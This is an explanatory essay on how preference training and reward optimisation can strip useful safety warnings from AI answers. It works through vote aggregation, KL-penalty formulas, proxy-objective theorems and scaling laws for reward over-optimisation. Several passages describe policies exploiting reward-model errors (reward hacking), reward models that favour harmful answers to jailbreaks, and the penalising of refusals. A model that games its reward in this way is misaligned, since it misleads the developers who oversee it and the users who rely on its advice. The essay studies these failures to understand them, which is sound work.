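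| Reddit | None found | Definite answer: +8 | Cautionary and corrective advice: 0 |
| Community Alignment | None found | Makes the answer depend on circumstances: +1 | None found |

Annotators mark down hedges in most of these datasets, but not all. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the person's situation made almost no difference, and in PKU-SafeRLHF a second feature, tentative language, is at +3. The smallest effects may be noise.

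The only entry close to a useful warning is the Reddit one, where cautionary advice neither helped nor hurt. That is weak evidence that people don't mind being warned, since the average may combine welcome warnings with irritating ones. The LMArena figure of −21 suggests that people do mind, because the feature it measures includes disclaimers. But that feature also includes hypothetical phrasing and attributing claims to third parties, and the figure doesn't separate stock disclaimers from ones that someone needed.

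The empty cells don't show that annotators are indifferent to warnings. Each dataset has only 32 features, so a sentence that appears in a small share of answers is unlikely to get its own. The features also explain some datasets poorly. In HH-RLHF, they captured only 30% of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance. Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can measure a preference only where the two answers differ. If both answers about mould mention ammonia, or neither does, the vote gives no information about how the annotator judged the warning.

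Annotators can mark down correct advice without objecting to it, because it doesn't fit the question. Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, the advice was out of place. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to put sustainability first and consider renting or thrift shopping. The annotators were arguably right to prefer the other answer. Movva and colleagues see a danger that a reward model will learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it. The same could happen to warnings. If annotators reject many pointless ones, the reward model could also mark down useful ones,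 such as the warning about ammonia.

### Where annotators disagree

The datasets disagree most sharply about refusals. LMArena's voters penalize them, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalize compliance with harmful requests. This is partly because the refusals differ. Hosking and colleagues counted only refusals of reasonable requests as errors, and hardly anyone defends those. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found that the refusal feature was strongest where one model correctly declined a toxic request and the other wrote what the visitor wanted, often sexual or violent material. The visitors had typed those requests themselves, whereas an annotator paid to judge someone else's request has no wish to see it granted.

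Developers often mix such datasets, and the conflicting votes may partly cancel or push the model in unintended directions. Annotators within a dataset also differ. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Training on pooled votes can hide this minority's preference.

Movva and colleagues also took up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal counted as the winner. They trained a small reward model, based on the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, once on the original data and once on the altered data. The altered data raised accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the right answer. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the test's other subjects,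 which include mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The paper's abstract reports this as a 37% safety gain, meaning that the reward model's accuracy rose by 37 percentage points. Movva and colleagues didn't train a chat model with the reward model, so the figure doesn't show how much safer a chatbot's answers would become. Even the improved reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong. But the result does show that relatively few votes can make a reward model much less accurate on safety questions, since the two LMArena releases they drew on contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

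The same swap also changed the ranking of chat models, which LMArena calculates from its visitors' votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo rating scale, which comes from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer that wants to place high in the original ranking therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less, whether or not the refusals were right.

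Relabelling worked because the researchers were confident that they knew better than the voters, and it is easier to be confident about requests for illegal material than about household advice. To relabel comparisons involving warnings, someone would have to read the pairs in which the answer with a warning lost and decide which warnings readers needed. Swapping the labels on all of these pairs would also reward the stock disclaimers that annotators were right to reject.

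## How can a slight preference remove advice almost completely?

Annotators who split 55 to 45 in favour of the bleach answer without the warning are close to indifferent, but a model trained on their votes may almost never give the warning. Pooling the votes discards how much the warning matters to each person, and optimisation then turns a small gap in score into a large change in what the model writes. Advice can disappear when space is short, even if annotators have nothing against it.

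### Votes record direction, not strength

When the warning is worth 100 units to one asker in 20 and makes the answer one unit worse for each of the others, it adds 4.05 units per asker on average. If the askers vote, each judging correctly for their own household, 19 in 20 choose the answer without the warning. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this 95% majority into a score lead of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The calculation doesn't use the figure of 100. If the gas were deadlier and the warning were worth 10,000 units to that one asker, its average value would be about 499 units, but the vote would still be 95 to 5. The vote would also be 95 to 5 if the warning were worth only 5 units to that asker, although its average value would then be −0.70 and the majority would be right to drop it.

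The votes are identical in all three cases, so any rule that turns votes into scores gets at least one of them wrong. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that every fixed method that learns only from comparisons will, for some population, rank answers in a different order from their average value, even with unlimited data. They call anything that affects a vote but is missing from the training data "hidden context". In the bleach example, this is whether the voter keeps an ammonia-based cleaner.

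Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority then have slightly less to read, but poorer students lose information that would have shown them how to afford college.

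Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an old voting rule, rather than by their average value. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison, taken over all the answers it could face. The result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

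When the scores fit the annotators' votes as closely as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in those votes. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers have the same order by score as by average win rate.

With only two answers, this is plain majority voting. With three, the answer that most annotators prefer can get a lower score than another. Suppose annotators also see answer C, which leaves out the warning and adds a long-winded opening. Of every 100 annotators, 55 want the warning and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45 dislike the warning even more than the padding and rank them B, C, A. Answer A, with the warning, beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its average win rate is 55%. Answer B gets 45% against A but wins every comparison with C, so its average is 72.5%. The best-fitting scores put B ahead of A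 by about 0.53, which predicts that B would win 63% of their comparisons, although it actually wins 45%. B scores higher than A only because the comparisons include C, which no annotator ranked first.

Developers rarely choose this rule deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of work connecting machine learning with voting theory, notes that preference training follows a voting rule even when its designers intend to stay neutral on how to weigh people's preferences.

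Siththaranjan and colleagues show that votes rank answers by their average value if people's reactions to each answer vary around its average in the same way, and independently of their reactions to other answers. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. Small differences in taste about tone might come close to meeting these conditions. Safety warnings don't, because nearly all of a warning's value goes to a few people.

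Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count in a second way, which makes the loss easier to see. The count replaces the value an answer has for each person with the answer's position in that person's ranking. Moving up one place counts the same whether it saves someone a moment's reading or a trip to hospital. They don't treat this as always a fault, since a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. People could also exaggerate how strongly they feel in such a system, although voters can gain from misreporting their preferences under Borda as well.

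A small simulation confirmed the theory. The alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, all voters valued each alternative at the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half of the voters valued it at twice the number and the other half at zero. The average value therefore rose steadily up to 1, but the Borda count fell from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, where opinions divided. The scores that ordinary preference learning produced followed the Borda count closely.

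The researchers then tested the effect of pooling using HH-RLHF, a real dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then gave these models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into doing something harmful.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
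|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

When trained on both sets of votes, the reward model preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks, although half of the data came from annotators who judged harmlessness. Almost any way of pooling the votes would give a figure between the other two, so this test, unlike the simulation, doesn't point specifically to the Borda count. It does show that a competing judgement can outweigh a safety judgement in a trained reward model. The researchers didn't train a chat model on these scores.

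### What inconsistent voters reveal

The 95% majority depends on the assumption that people vote against the warning however little they mind it. Real voters are less consistent, which can help preserve the warning. People who hardly mind it may choose almost at random, while those who would have been poisoned without it choose it nearly every time.

Suppose each person's votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and a loss of one unit makes them vote against the warning 51% of the time. A gain of 100 units then makes them vote for the warning 99% of the time. Across all askers, the answer with the warning wins by 51 to 49. If the gains and losses stay the same but people react to them ten times as sharply, their votes become more consistent. A loss of one unit then makes them vote against the warning 62% of the time, and the answer with the warning loses by 59 to 41.

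Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value can be lost with voters of this kind. They put each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let k stand for how sharply people respond to differences. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one with probability σ(k). They then define distortion as

best achievable average value / average value after training

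taking the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, training achieves only half of what was possible.

To find a limit that applies to every method, they construct a population in which a small minority gets a value of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The majority gets a very small value from every answer except that one. By choosing the size of the minority, they can make every comparison split exactly 50 to 50. The votes then contain no clue to which answer is special, and yet its average value is higher than that of the others by a factor of

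(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

At k = 5, which matches the 51% in the example above, the factor is about 2.5. The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens. Even a very strong preference can only raise a person's chance of voting for an answer from 50% to just under 100%, so one person's large gain counts for less than many small gains with the same total. This limit holds when each person makes a single comparison and there are many answers to choose from.

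Standard preference training can do worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is at most the square of that factor, or about 6.4 at k = 5. With a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with k. In those cases, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers the policy can realistically give, because few comparisons are between them, much as answer C distorted the scores of A and B. The construction requires the answers in the preference data to differ greatly from those the reference policy writes. It is not known whether the distortion can be as bad when the two match.

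These are worst cases, and nobody has measured how consistently people vote on safety warnings. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) doubt that inconsistency in votes reliably indicates how strong a preference is. A developer would need to know in advance exactly how strength affects the votes. Even then, the votes may not contain enough information. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove this for a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's chance of winning is proportional to its value.

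Their main result concerns a loss that remains even if annotators agree, make no mistakes, and answer unlimited questions during training. They assume a trained model has a limited number of ways to answer and a limited ability to recognise which one suits a prompt. In the comparison with an election, the prompts are the voters. For example, a model might receive 20 similar questions about cleaning without being able to tell which one involves a dangerous mixture. If it always adds a line about hazards, 19 answers become slightly worse and one becomes much better. A perfect annotator would correctly prefer the plain answer in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but a model trained to follow those choices would drop the line from all 20.

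Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for every pretrained model and every method that uses only comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model falls far short of the best it could have achieved. It falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways it can answer. The theorem doesn't identify these goals, so we can't conclude from it that safety advice is one of them. They suggest that the danger is greatest for what they call compromise candidates, which do well across all prompts but seldom win on any particular one. They also point out that adding a fairly small number of absolute scores to the comparisons would, in theory, prevent most of the loss.

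They tested the idea on backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a problem to check or revise its work. Like a warning, backtracking is usually unnecessary but sometimes essential. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both when given the instructions OpenAI had written for InstructGPT's labellers and when simply asked to choose the better answer. The experiment had no human annotators, but it shows how judging one answer at a time can count against a habit that helps only occasionally.

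### From a small gap to almost no warnings

Pooling can reverse the order of two answers, but it doesn't explain how a warning that 45% of annotators wanted could disappear from nearly every answer. For that we need the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which DPO also relies on. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, sets out the derivation in full. For a single prompt, the policy has to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

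sum over y of π(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The probabilities must add up to one. The usual way to handle such a condition is to add a constant λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and set the slope with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Apart from the score and the ratio of probabilities, everything in this equation is the same for every answer. It follows that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

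π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective curves downwards everywhere (it is strictly concave), so this is the only maximum.

For the two bleach answers, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp(−(r_B − r_A)/β)

For the gap of 0.20 that a 55% majority produces, the last factor is (45/55)^(1/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of the warning by 45/55, the odds that annotators preferred it, once at β = 1 and ten times at β = 0.1.

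Suppose 80% of the reference policy's answers included the warning, which is odds of 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 we multiply 4 by 45/55 ten times and get odds of 0.54 to 1, so 35% of answers still include it. The table gives the share for other values of β and for other majorities.

| β | 51% prefer no warning | 55% prefer no warning | 95% prefer no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 77% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 35% | below 0.001% |
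| 0.05 | 64% | 6.7% | below 0.001% |
| 0.02 | 35% | 0.02% | below 0.001% |

At β = 0.02, a majority of 55% reduces the warning to about one answer in 5,700, because dropping it raises the reward by more than the penalty. If the policy drops the warning altogether, 80% of its answers gain 0.20 in score, which raises the average reward by 0.16. Its KL divergence from the reference policy rises to −log 0.2, or about 1.61, which adds a penalty of only 0.03 at β = 0.02. At β = 1 the penalty would be 1.61, ten times the gain, so the policy hardly changes.

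Removing this warning can produce a divergence of at most about 1.61 on that prompt. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence with about 13 drafts. A KL penalty discourages a policy from giving answers that the reference policy was unlikely to give, but the reference policy already omitted the warning in one answer in five, so a policy that always omits it need not give unlikely answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference policy could already produce.

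Repeating the training has a similar effect to lowering β. Some developers run several rounds and use each round's policy as the reference policy for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, k rounds with penalty β give the same policy as a single round with β/k. With β = 0.1, the share of bleach answers with the warning would fall from 80% to 35% after one round, to 6.7% after two and to 0.02% after five, even though no single round moves the policy far from its starting point. In practice, a policy trained over several rounds can differ in quality from one trained with a lower β.

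Best-of-n sampling picks the draft with the highest score, however small its lead. If the reward model scores every draft without the warning even slightly above every draft with it, the user sees the warning only when all n drafts contain it, whether the majority against the warning was 51% or 95%. If each draft has an 80% chance of containing the warning, all of them contain it 41% of the time with four drafts and 2.8% of the time with 16.

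### How far the formula can be trusted

The figures in the table assume that everything else affecting the score is distributed the same way among answers with the warning as among those without it. Real answers may not satisfy this. If answers that mention ammonia also tend to give clearer instructions, and annotators reward the clarity, the warning may survive or even become more common. If the warning tends to come with a paragraph of stock disclaimers, it will disappear faster than the table shows.

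The figures also assume that training reaches the optimum given by the formula. Developers often stop before then, and if a policy starts with the warning in 80% of its answers, stopping early can leave the share anywhere between 80% and the optimum. Training also adjusts the same network for all prompts at once, so what the network learns about warnings on other prompts affects this answer too.

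The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Its value then depends on everything else the policy is learning, and nobody sets it with the ammonia warning in mind.

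A low β also amplifies random error in the votes. If 55% of all possible annotators prefer the answer without the warning, a majority in a sample of 100 will still favour the warning about one time in seven. The same amplification can also make advice more common. If 55% had voted for the warning, training at β = 0.1 would have raised its share from 80% to 97%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) study this amplification in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores what a minority wants, "preference collapse". If 51% of people prefer one answer and training has no KL penalty, the optimal policy gives that answer every time. With the penalty, the policy matches the vote shares exactly only if β is 1 and the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer. They note that at β = 0.1 a majority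 of more than 70% becomes a share of more than 99%. If the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer, the formula gives a share of more than 99% for a majority of only 62%.

They also identify the reference policy as a source of collapse. When they drew pairs of answers from two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy often assigned one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because a model calculates a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so longer texts come out less probable. Their comparison is between two exact texts, but for the bleach warning we need the combined probability of all the answers that contain it, which can be 80% even if each answer is improbable.

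Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that makes the policy give answers in proportion to the preferences in the reward model. This would prevent the collapse, but matching isn't the right aim for safety advice. If votes went 55 to 45 against the warning, a random 45% of askers would see it, whether or not they had ammonia in the cupboard. Proportionate shares may be right for matters of taste, but a fact that could prevent a poisoning should be included for everyone or for no one, depending on who is likely to be asking.

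### When advice competes for space

If annotators are evenly split over the warning, the gap in score is zero and, by the formula, the warning stays in 80% of answers. It can still disappear if other content takes up its space. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this in a general model of an optimiser whose goal omits some of what people care about.

In their model, a state of the world has several attributes, and its true value rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum. The optimiser receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. Their first theorem states that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

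Suppose a state has the highest possible proxy score, but an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some resources without lowering the proxy score. Using those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes raises the score. This contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest possible, so every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

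To apply this to an answer about mould, let x be its directness, y its tone and z its safety advice, none of which can fall below zero. Let the limit on space and attention be x² + y² + z² ≤ 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of limit in an example about recommending content online. The true value is x + y + z, but annotators notice only x + y. The table shows how one answer changes as optimisation proceeds.

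| Stage | x | y | z | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Spare room used up | 5.05 | 5.05 | 7 | 10.10 | 17.10 |
| Highest true value | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 11.55 | 17.32 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the answer can improve without losing anything, and its true value rises quickly. Trading away a little safety advice then raises the true value slightly more. After that, each trade makes the answer worse, but the proxy keeps rising until no safety advice is left.

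Even so, the final answer is better than the one we started with, at 14.14 against 13. It would be a loss if we had started from (5, 5, 6), which is worth 16. By the theorem, the omitted attribute will go to its minimum, but whether people end up worse off depends on how good the answers were before and how much the advice matters. If each unit of safety were worth about 17% more than a unit of directness, the final answer would be worse than even the original (3, 3, 7).

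A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions under which a loss is certain. For any level of true value, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which here means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing benefits as it grows, or when further increases use up more and more resources. If this condition is met and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value down to any level, however low. If the condition isn't met, there is no such guarantee.

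The proviso matters for advice because an answer can't contain less than no safety advice, which limits the damage from leaving it out. For the bleach answers, the limit is the harm to everybody who needed the warning and didn't get it. Leaving safety advice out of other answers, such as those about drug doses, could do much more harm.

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment contracts long before. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) considered workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, have a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The stronger the incentive, the more time they move to tested material. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay, even when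 the employer can measure some of the work accurately.

Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers will put in some effort without extra pay, so a teacher on a fixed wage will still teach things that no test covers. The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such habits and sacrifices anything the proxy omits. A language model in preference training falls between the two. It starts with the reference policy's habit of giving warnings, and the KL penalty discourages it from abandoning that habit. Raising β works much like weakening a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also found that the damage depends on whether the tasks compete for effort. If writing clearer instructions made a model more likely to mention hazards, rewarding clarity would also increase warnings.

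Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't include a KL penalty, so we can't use them to work out how far a real policy would go towards the minimum. They also assume that the proxy always rewards more of the attributes it includes. If annotators stop noticing improvements in directness once an answer is clear enough, there is less pressure to cut the warning to make room for more directness. If the proxy gives safety even a little weight, the highest-scoring answer also keeps some of it. With the proxy x + y + 0.2z, that answer in the example becomes about (7.0, 7.0, 1.4), whose true value is 15.4.

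The theorems assume that annotators give omitted advice no weight, but an annotator who prefers shorter answers gives it negative weight, because each extra sentence counts against the answer. Training would then favor removing the warning even if the model had unlimited space.

Competition for space can also produce the same gap in score as a vote against the warning, even if most annotators don't oppose it. Suppose an answer about mould has room for one more sentence. Annotators are evenly split over whether the ammonia warning would improve the answer, but 55% think a tip about using a soft brush would improve it. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, the tip scores 0.20 higher than the warning. If 80% of the reference policy's answers used the space for the warning and the rest used it for the tip, training at β = 0.1 would leave the warning in 35% of answers.

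## How is lost advice related to reward over-optimisation in general?

In the bleach example, the policy drops the warning because annotators slightly preferred answers without it. Most research on over-optimisation concerns a different failure, in which the policy gives answers that the reward model scores highly but the annotators dislike. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, but the best-known measurements cover only the second failure, so we can't use them to estimate how much useful advice training removes.

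### How measured quality rises and falls

In an early case of over-optimisation, reported in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used an early version of their reward model to train several policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty. Annotators compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Training improved the summaries when the penalty was strong. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further gains but annotators liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences. Optimising ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, stopped helping even sooner and at a lower level of quality.

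Plotting such curves precisely takes a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the annotators. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers set aside a tenth of these choices for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to score the policy's answers.

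The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

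Here a reflects how fast the score improves at first, and b how fast the improvement wears off. Each method has its own values of a and b. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 drafts. With further selection, the score falls back to zero, where it started, at d = 4.

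Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the score climbed higher before it fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The size of the policy mattered less than they had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

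In these experiments, using a KL penalty to prevent the fall worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a policy with a penalty settled at a point that a policy without one passed through. The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence, but not the gold score.

One likely reason is that the penalty applies to any departure from the reference policy, whether the change improves an answer or exploits a mistake in the proxy. Lowering β makes the policy follow the proxy more closely but doesn't change how the proxy ranks answers. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who raises β to preserve the bleach warning will also preserve more of the flaws in the reference policy's answers.

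KL divergence is also a poor guide to how much an answer has changed in substance. Removing one sentence about ammonia, for example, changes the advice a lot while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that small, well-aimed changes can have this effect on a policy's behaviour, and in their experiments reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

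The same pattern appears with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. Many of the models with weak KL constraints did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest, while the largest hardly deteriorated when trained with IPO.

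The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, though a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a training problem with too few constraints. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair, so training can widen the gap while making both answers less probable and moving the lost probability to answers that nobody has compared. The quality of a policy's summaries was also only weakly related to how accurately its implied scores predicted the annotators' choices.

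### How much more data helps

If a proxy's mistakes cause the decline, training it on more comparisons should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that it did, but they couldn't describe the effect with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). In their model, the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers then scores about σ√(2 log n) above average. For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

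To find the best answer, though, a policy needs information about it. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, and only some share p of them will suit a given prompt. In the model, the comparisons give no information about any other answer. Aouad and colleagues prove that no training method can beat this limit:

average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. The gain therefore scales roughly as √min(log M, K). If p is 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the limit set by the data from 3.9σ to 4.9σ. A hundred times as much data buys about a quarter more improvement. The formula also suggests how to choose K. It should grow with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

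Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, while √M explained 80% and M explained 57%. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't really distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M predicted the results significantly better. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

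If annotators are wrong about the warning, this recipe could make the problem worse. A developer with more data would allow a larger divergence, which lets a 55% majority remove the warning more completely.

### What a gold model leaves out

In a gold-model study, the gold score replaces the annotators' judgement, so the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score measures only reward-model error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They note that over-optimisation can also arise from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which their experiments don't capture.

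The bleach example shows what such a study would miss. Suppose the reward model has learned the 55 to 45 split exactly, and 80% of the reference policy's answers contain the warning. As before, the warning is worth 4.05 units to the average asker. The table compares the best policy for each value of β with the reference policy.

| β | Answers with the warning | KL divergence | Annotators' preference for the trained policy | Change in actual value per asker |
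|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.003 | 50.2% | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.48 | 52.3% | −1.82 |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 1.27 | 53.7% | −2.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.02% | 1.61 | 54.0% | −3.24 |

Actual quality falls from the start, but annotators like the policy more at every step. A gold model trained to imitate them would also give it rising scores, so neither measure would reveal the decline.

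More votes from the same kind of annotators would make this outcome more certain. Going from 100 votes to 1,000 cuts the chance of an accidental majority for the warning from about one in seven to less than one in 1,000.

Collecting fresh votes during training helps with reward-model error for a different reason. The new comparisons include answers of the kind the policy now writes, so the reward model no longer has to guess about them. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)). The total is

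R = d × (a − b log d + b log k)

which is b × d × log k more than a single round would achieve. On the bleach prompt there is no such gain to be had. Annotators who see the new answers still prefer the ones without the warning.

Real training can involve both kinds of error, in which case annotators' preference peaks after actual quality does. In the earlier best-of-n example, the gold score was d × (1 − 0.25d), which peaks at d = 2. If annotators also overrate the new answers by 0.5 for each unit of d because useful advice is disappearing, actual quality is d × (0.5 − 0.25d), which peaks at d = 1, or about six drafts. By d = 2, where annotators' preference peaks, actual quality is back at zero, so a developer who stopped there would have given users no improvement.

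Detecting annotator error requires someone to judge the answers by a different standard. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which annotators rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. The annotators preferred summaries copied from the original text. For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback. Annotators then agreed with researchers in 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). This agreement shows that annotators applied the researchers' standard, but both groups could still overlook the same omission.

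*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a similar distinction for machine learning in general. A trained model can fall short of its objective because the network is too limited, the data are incomplete or the training stops too early. The objective itself may also differ from what the developer intended. Larger networks, more data and longer training address only the first group of problems.

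Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimisation is too much. That seems too strong for reward-model error, since Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score would peak for proxies of different sizes. But they needed a gold score to measure, and to get one for the actual quality of advice, we would first have to find out what happened to the people who followed it.

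### Four ways a proxy can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed a widely used classification of Goodhart's law in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises its four types as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The bleach example doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy is the true goal plus noise. Selecting the highest scores then selects partly for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where quality X and noise Z are independent and both follow bell curves. Among answers with proxy score s, average quality is

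mean of X + (s − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, the last fraction is 3/4, so answers that score four points above average are only three points better in actual quality. Quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in *a* to regressional Goodhart and most of the later decline to extremal Goodhart.

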